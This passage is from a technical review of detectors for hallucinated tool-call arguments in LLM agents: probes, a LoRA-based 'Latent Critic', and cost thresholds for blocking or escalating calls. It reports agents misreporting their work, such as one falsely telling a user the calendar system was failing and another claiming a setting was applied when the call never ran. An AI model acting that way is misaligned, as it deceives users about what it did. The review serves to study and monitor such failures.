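| Llama-3.1 (8) | 0.848 | 0.870 | **0.888** |
| Phi-4 (14) | 0.882 | **0.917** | 0.907 |

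These AUROCs are far higher than those of token probabilities, which scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on three of the five models where Noël and colleagues tested them. The larger Phi-4 model was more confident in its wrong calls than in its correct ones. On four models, agreement among five samples was no better than guessing at identifying wrong calls. On Gemma, the samples agreed more often when the call was wrong, as one would expect if the model kept inventing the same argument.

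This is hard to reconcile with the earlier success of repeated sampling on the same dataset. A method that catches 73% of hallucinated calls without false alarms cannot have an AUROC near 0.5. The experiments use different models and measure agreement differently, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the results depends on details of the setup.

Token probabilities also did better than repeated sampling in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on BFCL. Summing the negative log probabilities of a call's tokens gave a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for sampling ten calls. The models gave the tokens in a call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions, so repeated samples tend to be the same call with small differences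 in punctuation. The few uncertain tokens often include the error. An operator without white-box access should therefore try token probabilities before ruling them out.

### Does model size decide which detector is best?

Noël and colleagues recommend the layer-wise detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the trajectory detector for models with 8 billion. They suggest that signs of hallucination are concentrated in a few layers of small models but spread across many layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the layer-wise detector overfits.

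The results do not support such a rule. The hidden-state probe had the highest score on four of the five models below 4 billion parameters. Only one model was tested at 8 billion and one at 14 billion, so any difference at those sizes could come from something other than size. The test sets were also small, with roughly 110 to 150 calls. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the 95% intervals were 0.78 to 0.91 for the hidden-state probe and 0.83 to 0.94 for the trajectory detector. These intervals overlap, so they give little reason to prefer either detector. They do not rule out a real difference, however, because both detectors scored the same calls.

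A second experiment makes the rule even less convincing. To separate the effects of model size and model design, Noël and colleagues repeated the comparison on the three Llama models alone, with about 437 calls for each. The hidden-state probe was best at every size, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.92. The layer-wise detector scored only 0.57, 0.67 and 0.84, partly because it used measures from just eight layers. The hidden-state score for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.07 higher than in the first experiment, which the paper attributes to the small sample. That change is larger than the trajectory detector's earlier 0.04 advantage.

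The paper's explanation for the trajectory detector's failure on Phi-4 Mini is also doubtful. It attributes the failure to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several attention heads share part of their computation. The paper reports that the three Llama models use the same design, yet the trajectory detector scored at least 0.856 on all of them in the main comparison.

Yeats and colleagues, by contrast, found that detection was better on larger models. They trained linear probes on the last token of each call and left out models that made too many errors. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models of 70 billion parameters than for models of around 8 billion. Probes in the middle and later layers tended to beat those at the last layer, which Healy and colleagues had used. The model's training also mattered, as probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.72 to 0.83 on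 Hermes-3, a model that others had trained for tool use from the same base. Part of this gap may reflect the kinds of error, since most of Llama's mistakes were arguments of the wrong type. Still, AUROC can differ more between two models of the same size than between the detectors in the table.

More encouragingly, many of the probes still scored above 0.75 when Yeats and colleagues trained them on some kinds of error and tested them on others. But at a threshold that caught 90% of the wrong calls, probes in the later layers also wrongly flagged about a third of the correct calls by the 70-billion-parameter models and more than half of those by the smaller ones.

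Combining the two kinds of signal did not help. Noël and colleagues took a weighted average of the hidden-state and trajectory scores, which performed between 0.020 worse and 0.004 better than the best single detector for each model. Training a classifier on both sets of numbers did not reliably improve results either. They conclude that the detectors mostly catch the same errors. An operator can therefore start with whichever signal the serving software provides, though the software may limit the choice. Yeats and colleagues generated their calls with vLLM, which gave access only to the last layer, so they had to run every finished call through a second program.

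### Several calls at once and calls in sequence

An agent often makes more than one call. Noël and colleagues took detectors trained only on single calls and tested them on 500 harder examples from BFCL. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the hidden-state probe's AUROC fell to 0.68, but the interval is 0.54 to 0.83, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The layer-wise detector scored 0.84. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, both scored about 0.90. The paper describes all 500 examples as having two to four simultaneous calls, but in one of the three BFCL categories it used, the model has to choose one of several functions and make a single call, as Ye and colleagues explain.

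Simultaneous calls do not depend on each other's results, whereas the hotel booking copies its date from the airline's confirmation. Noël and colleagues say they have not tested chains of dependent calls like this one. A detector based on hidden states or attention might let the hotel call pass because the copying looks normal.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) come closer to this setting in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in banking, travel and office work. In runs without any attack, hidden-state probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the average token entropy of the call. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The probe was at a disadvantage because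 it read the hidden state just before the model began the call, so it could not use the arguments. The labels compare each step with a reference and do not show which errors came from earlier steps.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scores a model's calls twice, once with correct earlier calls in the context and once with the model's own earlier calls, including its mistakes. The difference between the scores shows how much earlier mistakes contribute to later ones. Running a detector under both conditions would show whether it can still detect a false value after a tool has repeated it.

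### Needing a tool and not calling it

When a model bypasses a tool, these detectors have no tool call to read. Bhandari and Lingthep had to leave 311 steps out of their comparison for this reason. A probe for bypass has to read the hidden states somewhere else, such as at the last token of the prompt, just before the model either calls a tool or answers directly.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on any question it failed at least once. They then offered each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions.

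The models often skipped a tool they needed or called one they didn't need. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems but did not use it for 1,559 (75%) of them. Qwen3-8B skipped the calculator on only 24% of the problems that required it, but called it for 1,526 problems that the model could solve alone. Across all models, the two kinds of mismatch together occurred on 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions.

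Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes on the models' hidden states, one to predict whether a tool was necessary and the other to predict whether the model would call it. They traced individual questions through two of the models and found that in most mismatches between need and action, the first probe was right but the model acted differently. At the last layer, just before the model starts its reply, the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern.

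They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. A probe could predict that a multiplication needs a calculator just from the length of the problem, even if the model doesn't use that information when deciding whether to call one. The probes for necessity were indeed less successful on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. The right angle between the two probes' weights adds little evidence, because the weights will tend to be unrelated whenever the model's tool calls have little to do with its needs.

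The signal is still useful. Cheng and colleagues let the probe control the first token of the reply, forcing a tool call when it predicted a need and preventing one when it did not. On questions held back from training, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's mismatches from 38% to 15% in arithmetic and from 29% to 16% on factual questions. Asking the models whether they needed a tool was much less reliable, and Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need one for any of the factual questions.

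A model that skips the calculator and gets a sum wrong may not have pretended to use it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks closer to the invented booking number, such as questions about fictional people and events that only the tool can answer. Across all the paper's tasks, linear probes predicted the need for a tool with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. By default, the models called tools too often. But when two Llama models were prompted to reason first about whether they needed a tool, they wrote that they would call one and then almost never produced a valid call. The larger model's accuracy fell from 83% to 48%. The probe still detected the need for a tool in both models.

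The signal was weaker on another dataset. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe missed about 26% of the steps that required a tool, for both GPT-OSS and a Gemma model. It also wrongly predicted that a tool was needed in 23% of the other steps for GPT-OSS and 32% for Gemma.

Sometimes the software around the model causes a bypass. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs of commercial models in which no tool call was executed. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software prioritized the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the user received the model's prediction of the tool's result. The software can prevent this without a probe by stopping the model as soon as the call is complete, running the tool, and then letting the model continue.

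## Naming the invented argument so that the agent can correct it

A single score can keep the flight call from reaching the airline, but it doesn't identify which argument was wrong. The agent might change the destination and keep the invented date. The Latent Critic, which Vijayvargiya and Lokesh presented in August 2026, outputs a short label such as "ungrounded: date" instead of a score, so the software can show the agent which argument to fix.

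Such a label marks an ungrounded parameter, which the researchers call a failure of specification grounding. It doesn't cover format errors, such as copying the user's word "tomorrow" into a field that needs a calendar date.

### A simulated user with a hidden list

To train the Critic, the researchers needed many calls for which they knew what the user had and had not said. They had a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters play the user. It received a goal, such as a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027, and revealed it gradually in vague requests. With every message, the model updated a hidden list that marked each detail 1 if already revealed and 0 if not.

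| The user's latest message | from | to | date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to fly to Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent books the flight now, the label is "ungrounded: date". A call to a tool irrelevant to the goal gets "wrong_tool", and a sound call gets "ok".

Two further checks look for wrongly flagged arguments. A program first clears any flagged argument whose exact text appears in the user's messages. The large Qwen model then reviews the rest and clears those the user implied. The automatic labels agreed with human judgement 89% of the time.

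The first check can miss invented arguments. If a traveller mentions a concert on 19 March, the program would accept that as the flight date, even though the traveller has not chosen to fly that day. In the test data, 51% of the invented values also appeared somewhere in the conversation, so the training data may include many invented arguments labelled as sound. The test labels are more reliable because a human annotator corrected them.

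### The adapter and its trigger token

The agent writes its call with the model's original weights. Meanwhile, the same model with a LoRA adapter processes the same tokens, but the software ignores its predictions until the call is complete. The software then appends a trigger token, and the adapted model writes its label. The adapter never affects the agent's own text, so it doesn't need the penalty that Obeso and colleagues used to keep their adapted models close to the originals.

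The training loss, over about 16,000 labelled calls, is

L = −Σ log P(y(i) | conversation, call, y(1), …, y(i−1))

where y(1) is the trigger token and the other y(i) are the tokens of the label. The call's own text is not part of the sum, so the adapter gains nothing from learning to write calls. When the researchers included that text in the loss, detection accuracy fell by 8%. Leaving out the trigger token lowered it by 22%.

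The Latent Critic is in effect a second copy of the agent's model, lightly retrained as a judge, that reads the call while the agent writes it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe its adapter as amplifying a signal in the base model's hidden states, but an ordinary LoRA adapter also changes the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. As Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Activated LoRA*, the adapted model cannot reuse the keys and values that the original model has stored, and has to process the whole conversation itself.

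### Detection compared with a trained judge

The researchers compared the Critic with a separate judge, a Qwen3.5 model of about the same size, trained on the same examples and with an adapter of the same rank to write the same labels. A linear probe read the agent's unmodified hidden states. The first four rows of the table come from tasks like those in training, but with new tools. The last row comes from ToolAlpaca, a collection of tasks based on real-world programming interfaces. The agent was Qwen3-4B throughout.

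| | Latent Critic | Trained judge | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.782 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 38.7% | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 75.5% | 63.2% | 20.8% |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 97.2% | 70.8% | 41.5% |
| AUROC on ToolAlpaca | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.616 |

The first test set has 303 calls, of which about 106 contain an invented argument. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Critic caught 41 of them, the judge 30 and the probe 4. But this rate allows only about two false alarms, so the scores of two or three sound calls can change the recall considerably. At 10%, where the results are more stable, the Critic caught 103 and the judge 75.

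The probe's test left out calls to the wrong tool, which the other two detectors recognise easily, so the comparison is not quite even. But even if both had ranked all of those calls perfectly, their AUROCs on the remaining calls would be about 0.95 and 0.87, still clearly higher than the probe's. The Critic also named the invented arguments more accurately than the judge, with an exact match in 84% of cases against 71%.

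The Critic and the judge receive the same tokens, so the Critic's lead can't come from information that the text lacks. The Critic may do better because it shares most of its weights with the model that wrote the call, or because Qwen3 suits the task better than Qwen3.5. Testing the Critic on calls written by a different model would help separate these explanations. The judge has 4 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence of how well a much larger one would do.

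The Critic's lead over the judge almost disappeared with a second agent, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a Llama model trained for tool use. On tasks like those in training, the Critic scored 0.926 and the judge 0.903. On ToolAlpaca they scored 0.649 and 0.630, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.03 on each score, and the probe scored 0.514, close to guessing. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh suggest that the internal signal weakens when the agent's writing deteriorates on unfamiliar tasks. But the judge, which doesn't use the agent's weights, also scored much lower on ToolAlpaca, so the Llama model's calls may have been harder to classify there, or their labels less reliable.

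### The alarm comes with the argument's name

To find out when the signal appears, the researchers inserted the trigger token at different points in calls from 500 scenarios. The Critic gave the label "ungrounded" an average probability of 19.5% before the call, 16.3% after the function name, and 95.2% immediately after the key of the invented argument, such as `"date":`.

The Critic therefore gives no useful warning before the agent starts the call, when the agent could still ask the user for the date. It does respond before the agent writes the value, so the software could stop the call with the date field still empty. The signal at this point can't depend on which day the agent invents. Starting to fill in a date when the conversation contains none is enough to trigger it, and a judge reading the unfinished call could notice the same thing.

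The low early readings are harder to interpret because the trigger token always followed a complete call in training, so the adapter never learned to make a prediction any earlier. A detector trained on the end of the prompt might find a signal there, as Cheng and colleagues' probes did when predicting whether a tool was needed.

### What the patching test establishes

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state influences a model's output. Researchers save the state from one run, insert it into another and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a state from the first prompt makes the model complete the second with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that state carried enough information to change the answer.

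Vijayvargiya and Lokesh saved the Critic's hidden state at the trigger token after a call with an invented argument. They then inserted it at the trigger token after a sound call, one layer at a time. Inserting it in the late layers made the Critic label the sound call "ungrounded" in 96% of cases. When they inserted it in the first 20 layers, the probability of that label stayed below 5%.

They conclude that the classification works independently of the surface text, but the experiment can't establish this. The inserted state came from a run in which the Critic had read the invented argument, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state patched in at a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers computed. The Critic also computes the first word of its label from the trigger token's final state, so replacing that state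 near the end largely replaces the answer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task unrelated to hallucination, in which models fill in the subject of a sentence. Patching worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Patching the states at the date itself would show more about what the Critic relies on.

Another experiment compared the model's hidden states before and after training. A linear probe on the Critic's states scored 0.944 on the first test set and 0.915 on ToolAlpaca, compared with 0.782 and 0.616 on the original model's states. Fine-tuning does not always improve probe scores. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for linear probes on models fine-tuned to answer factual questions. But the Critic was trained to make the same distinction that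 the probe tests, and any successful classifier would be expected to separate the two groups in its later layers.

### Blocking the call or naming the argument

The researchers then tested whether the label helps the agent. They ran 500 tasks with no detector, with the Latent Critic and a generic error message, and with the Latent Critic and a specific one. The generic message said that the system had blocked the call because of a hallucination. The specific message also named the invented argument.

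| | No detector | Generic message | Argument named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed arguments that were correct (precision) | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required arguments that the agent executed correctly (recall) | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Sound calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Runs that recovered after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

Precision and recall describe the arguments that the agent executed, not the Critic's alarms. Both messages stopped the agent from executing many wrong arguments. The agent also completed less of what the user wanted when it received the generic message, but almost all of that loss disappeared when the message named the argument.

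The effect on completed tasks is less certain. Out of 500 tasks, the agent completed 82 without a detector, about 102 with blocking and a generic message, and about 111 when the message named the invented argument. Most of the gain came from blocking alone. The difference between the two messages is about nine tasks, or 1.8 percentage points, which is within the stated uncertainty of about two percentage points on each figure.

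Mistaken blocks fell even though the detector was the same, so the fall must come from the different calls that the agent made after each message. The rate of mistaken blocks in a running agent therefore depends on the agent's calls as well as on its detector.

Even when the Critic named the invented argument, the agent never recovered in 63% of the runs with a block. In one example, a user asked for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent invented the date, time and duration. The Critic named all three, but the agent asked only about the date and time, kept its guess of 30 minutes and was blocked again. It then falsely told the user that it was having trouble accessing the calendar system.

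In one successful recovery, the agent also made a false statement. It had chosen the "medium" power-saving mode for a user who had not specified one, and the Critic blocked the call. The agent then said that power saving "was set to" medium, although the call had not run. The user corrected the mode, and the next call was correct.

On ToolAlpaca, naming the argument raised precision from 52.5% to 66.8%, but the agent completed about 2% of tasks in any condition. Only 27% of the failed runs contained an invented argument or a wrong tool that the Critic could have flagged. Most of the others failed for reasons such as malformed calls.

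### Would a stronger agent need the name?

An agent that completes one task in six is a weak test of feedback, because a stronger agent might make better use of the argument's name or find the mistake without it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared error messages on five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. When the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, no wording changed the recovery rate by more than four percentage points compared with "Operation failed." The wording mattered much more when the call didn't reveal the problem. After a tool rejected a call for lack of permission, no run recovered if the message gave only the cause, but 53% did if it named the login tool needed to fix it.

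An invented date falls between these cases. The agent can reread the conversation and find that nobody gave a date, but the call itself has no visible defect. The results also suggest that a message should name the remedy, such as "ask the user for the travel date". If the message is only "You hallucinated the parameter", the agent is free to guess again. In one published example involving an alarm clock, the agent tried 07:00 after the Critic rejected 06:00.

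The agent must also be able to get the correct value. When Shan and colleagues told coding agents which file or code module was missing, the agents repaired 95 of 100 blocked calls, since they could find the right name on the disk. In a separate test on 79 tasks, blocking calls this way saved 16% of the running time, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without it. But only the user can supply a missing travel date, and even strong agents rarely ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users left some requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that asked for information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs (23.0% and 11.8%). Across the benchmark, 53% of the agents' questions were about something the user had already stated.

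An alternative is to train the agent to ask the user for missing information. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but does not name the company. The untrained agent assumed the company was Apple and added its stock, while the trained agent asked which company the user meant.

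A judge that reads only text can also name the fault. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM component that checks each proposed call before it runs. If it rejects the call, it gives the agent the type of problem, the evidence and a suggested correction. On airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the component raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.0% to 48.5%. The share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%. These gains are as modest as the Critic's, though the agents and tasks differed.

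### Ten milliseconds and a second copy

The Critic added less than 10 milliseconds per executed call in the closed-loop trial. By the time a call is complete, the adapted model has already processed it and only has to generate the trigger token and a label of typically two to five tokens. In a slower standalone setup, the delay was 58 milliseconds, compared with 884 for the judge and over 12 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples. The standalone figure is the fairer one to compare with the judge's, because a judge that also read the conversation in advance could probably save part of its delay.

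Although the check adds only a short delay, the adapted model has to process every token of the conversation and the call a second time and store a second set of keys and values. Greenewald and colleagues avoid this with an adapter that switches on only at a chosen token and reuses the original model's stored keys and values for everything before it. In their tests of models that evaluate another model's answer, this was up to 35 times faster than an ordinary adapter. A Latent Critic built this way could no longer apply its adapted weights to the conversation or the call, which might make it less accurate.

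### When a guess is a reasonable default

Many people would accept a 30-minute meeting without being asked, but the hidden list counts the duration as invented. Emails are also borderline. If a user says "Send an email about X", the agent has to write a subject and a body, and the Critic flags them although human reviewers might accept them. The Critic does accept generated text in tasks that clearly require it, such as summaries. It sometimes misses an invented detail when part of the value is grounded. For example, if the user gives a time of 2 PM and the tool needs a date and time in one field, the agent may invent the date.

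The list covers only the current conversation. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, separates missing details that an agent can infer from the user's history from those that only the user can supply. Someone who always books 30-minute meetings has arguably supplied the duration already. But even the best agent there asked for only 44.3% of the details that it could not have inferred, so an operator can't rely on the agent alone to tell the two apart. Naming the argument lets the operator ignore alarms about a meeting's duration and still block a call with an invented travel date, which a single score would not allow.

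Borderline cases also make the test labels less certain, because one person corrected all the labels. A second annotator might have labeled some of these cases differently. The Critic's lead over the judge at a 1% false positive rate is 11 calls, so a few different labels could change it noticeably.

The simulated users also limit these results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones, which raised the agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user, which is more than the Critic's whole gain from 16.4% to 22.1%. The comparison between generic and specific messages is more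 reliable than the absolute figures because both used the same user simulation. But recovery depends on the user continuing to answer questions, and a real traveller may lose patience sooner.

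## Turning a score into a decision to run, check or block

Even when a detector identifies the invented date, someone has to decide how high the score must be before the software stops the booking. Stopping a correct call delays the user, while running a fabricated one may spend money that nobody can get back. The right cut-off depends on which mistake is worse, and by how much.

### A threshold from two costs

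Let p be the probability that a call contains a fabrication, C_error the cost of running a fabricated call, and C_block the cost of blocking a sound one. Running the call has an expected cost of p · C_error, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p · C_error > (1 − p) · C_block, or

p > C_block / (C_block + C_error)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The costs in this table are invented for illustration, with a mistaken block always costing 1.

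| Call | C_block | C_error | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Reversible edit | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Irreversible payment | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |

With a 5% chance of fabrication, a search or an edit should run and a payment should not.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for tool calls, stated in terms of the probability that a call is correct. In their high-risk setting, a wrong call loses nine times as much as a correct one gains, so a call should run only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. They add that the losses should ideally include effects on later steps. Searching for an invented company name does little harm by itself, but it becomes expensive if the agent then pays whichever company turns up.

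The formula changes slightly when a check costs the same whether or not the call is sound, as when a person reviews it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) and *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) both derive this version, in which a review is worthwhile when p > C_review / C_error. If a review costs 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 25% for the edit and hardly changes for the payment, and reviewing a search is never worthwhile.

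### Why the score has to be a probability

The rule assumes that the score is calibrated, so that one in ten calls scored 0.1 is a fabrication. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector always reports half the true probability. Its AUROC stays the same, but an edit with a 30% chance of fabrication now scores 15% and runs. Running it has an expected cost of 1.2, compared with 0.7 for blocking it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju study a different bias, a fixed amount added to every probability, and prove that the expected cost rises with the size of that bias.

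Subramani and colleagues tested three Llama models, using the product of a call's token probabilities as the confidence score for deciding whether to run it. In the high-risk setting, where a correct call earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the models lost between 0.32 and 1.53 points per request on average. An agent that never called a tool would have scored 0. The researchers then trained a classifier that also compares the finished call with the text that each earlier layer would have produced. With this classifier, the models gained points, but only 0.01 to 0.02 per request. Calibration keeps an agent from making calls that are too risky, but a useful detector must also separate correct calls from wrong ones. A detector that gave every call the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct calls, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which calls to block.

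Low thresholds for high-stakes actions are the hardest to trust. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a hidden-state probe's calibration error reached 0.121 on one type of task. An average error of 12 percentage points makes a threshold of 0.5% meaningless. Checking such a threshold also takes a lot of data. Brom calculates that a gate must accept at least 597 test cases without an error to establish, with 95% credibility, that at least 99.5% of the calls it accepts are correct. That figure is an average over all accepted calls, and the error rate may be much higher for the riskiest ones.

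Operators should also apply the threshold in code instead of telling a model how bad each outcome is and letting it decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that one Qwen model tended to act on its own predictions once they were about 56% likely to be right, while a larger Qwen model tended to do so only at 81%. When the prompt said that an error was four times as bad as asking a person, the smaller model's share of correct decisions rose only from 62% to 64%. It rose to 79% when the model could also reason at length.

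Stating the costs in the prompt can even distort the probability a model reports. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compared two prompts for code reviews by four AI systems. One prompt gave equal costs, and the other described errors as ten times as costly. A program then applied the same threshold to both sets of probabilities, and the equal-cost prompt led to lower losses for every system. With that prompt, the program accepted at most 2.25% of the proposed changes, so the better policy was to approve almost nothing. This problem affects judge models but not probes, which have no prompt in which to state the costs.

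### Five fabrications in 100 calls

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare fabrications are. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 calls are fabricated. Detector A has 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, close to what the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues achieved on long answers. Detector B has 38.7% recall at a 1% false positive rate, the Latent Critic's result on tool calls. The last three rows use the invented costs above and assume all 100 calls are the same kind.

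| | No detector | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 0 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Correct alarms | 0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Fabricated calls that run | 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Sound calls blocked | 0 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Total cost if all are searches | 1.25 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Total cost if all are edits | 20 | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| Total cost if all are payments | 995 | 308 | 611 |

Detector A is a better choice than detector B for payments because it stops more bad payments, even though about three in four of its alarms are false, compared with one in three of B's. A catches 1.57 more fabrications than B but blocks 8.55 more sound calls, so it is worth using once a missed fabrication does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a mistaken block. For searches, using no detector does the least overall harm.

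A threshold chosen where hallucinations are common can fail where they are rare. *HalluScan* (2026) applied thresholds tuned on subjects with many hallucinations (93% of answers in one subject) to a set where only 2.5% of answers were hallucinated. The F1 score on that set was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 sound calls and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, with detector A and 18% with detector B. Real false alarms probably cluster, because a detector that wrongly flags an unusual street name may flag it in every call that contains it. Clustering would concentrate the false alarms in fewer tasks, with several in each.

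At the mistaken-block rates in Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's trial with a running agent, the same chance would be 86% with the generic error message and 44% with the message that named the argument.

### Six ways to respond

Blocking is crude because it doesn't show whether the alarm was correct. Other responses can, but each suits only some kinds of error. The invented flight date of 19 March illustrates how these responses differ.

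| Response | What it adds | Effect on the invented date |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | A lookup, or a judge model's reading of the conversation | A lookup confirms only that the flight exists, but a judge may notice that nobody gave a date |
| Sandbox | A trial run that shows what the call would change | The trial booking succeeds, so nothing looks wrong |
| Ask the user | The user's answer | The traveller supplies the right date |
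| Seek approval | A person's decision on the complete call | The traveller would probably notice the date, but a clerk might not |
| Regenerate | A second attempt by the same model | The model may invent the same date or a different one |
| Abort | Nothing | The agent books nothing, and the task fails |

A sandbox is much better at catching a command that would delete the wrong files, because the deletion shows up in a copy of the files. Regenerating a call works best when the software also supplies the information that was missing the first time.

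An agent can block fewer calls if asking the user does little harm. Suppose that asking counts as a loss of 0.1 on the scale above and always settles whether the call is right. For the reversible edit, the agent should then run the call when p is below 2.5% (0.1 / 4), block it when p is above 90%, and ask in between. It should start asking at 0.05% for the payment and at 40% for the search. *CATWAY* (2026) uses a pair of thresholds in this way to let a robot carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. If users tire of questions, the loss from asking rises and the middle range shrinks.

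### Choosing by consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, extend this comparison to a longer list of responses. Their software estimates the probability p that a call is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The consequence depends on the tool, for example whether it can move money, and on the size of the change. For each available response m the software computes

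J(m) = γ(m) · p · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m)

and picks the response with the lowest total. Here γ(m) is the share of errors that would remain after the response, k(m) is its computing cost and q(m) is the cost of the human attention it needs. The weights λ and μ put these costs on the same scale as the harm.

The available responses depend on whether an action can be undone. The software can use a sandbox only if the change is reversible or the tool has a trial mode, and it can request human approval only if the change is hard or impossible to reverse. If the user's intention is unclear, the software asks the user to clarify it before comparing the drawbacks of each response.

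The next table gives the totals for three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, using the paper's assumed costs with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

| Call | c | Run | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | – |
| Payment | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

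A gate that used only p would treat the three calls alike.

The evaluation was a simulation, with no language model or real tools. A program drew failure probabilities and consequences at random, and the researchers assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. Each simulated run had 20 actions. All the rules below except the first used the same amount of computing.

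| Rule | Runs with a serious error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the highest p first | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Check the highest p × c first | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Check the highest c first | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.5% | 0% |

When CASEL can only verify, its rate of serious errors rises from 7.0% to 15.5%, so the researchers attribute most of the improvement to matching the response to whether the action can be undone. The consequence matters too, because ranking by p alone still leads to serious errors in 14.8% of runs, even with the same range of responses. Multiplying p by c prevents slightly more serious errors than CASEL's formula, whose main benefit is needing fewer approvals. Ranking by c alone has the best result in this column partly because the column counts only errors with a consequence of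 at least 0.45. It did worse than both CASEL and p times c on average harm, which includes small errors.

These error rates depend on how well each response is assumed to work. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every response, CASEL's rate of serious errors rose from 7.0% to 21.0%. In another test, the user's intention was missing in 10% of actions, and asking about it reduced serious errors from 19.1% of runs to 8.4%, but the simulation assumed that a question removes 95% of the ambiguity. The agent that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested recovered in only 37% of runs with a block, even after it was told which argument it had invented. An operator would need to measure how well each response works before relying on the formula.

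### Aborting a run that will probably fail

An agent can also stop the whole task, which saves computing time if the task would have failed anyway. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes to predict failure from the hidden state at the end of each of the agent's first six actions. If a probe's score exceeds the threshold for that action, the software aborts the run.

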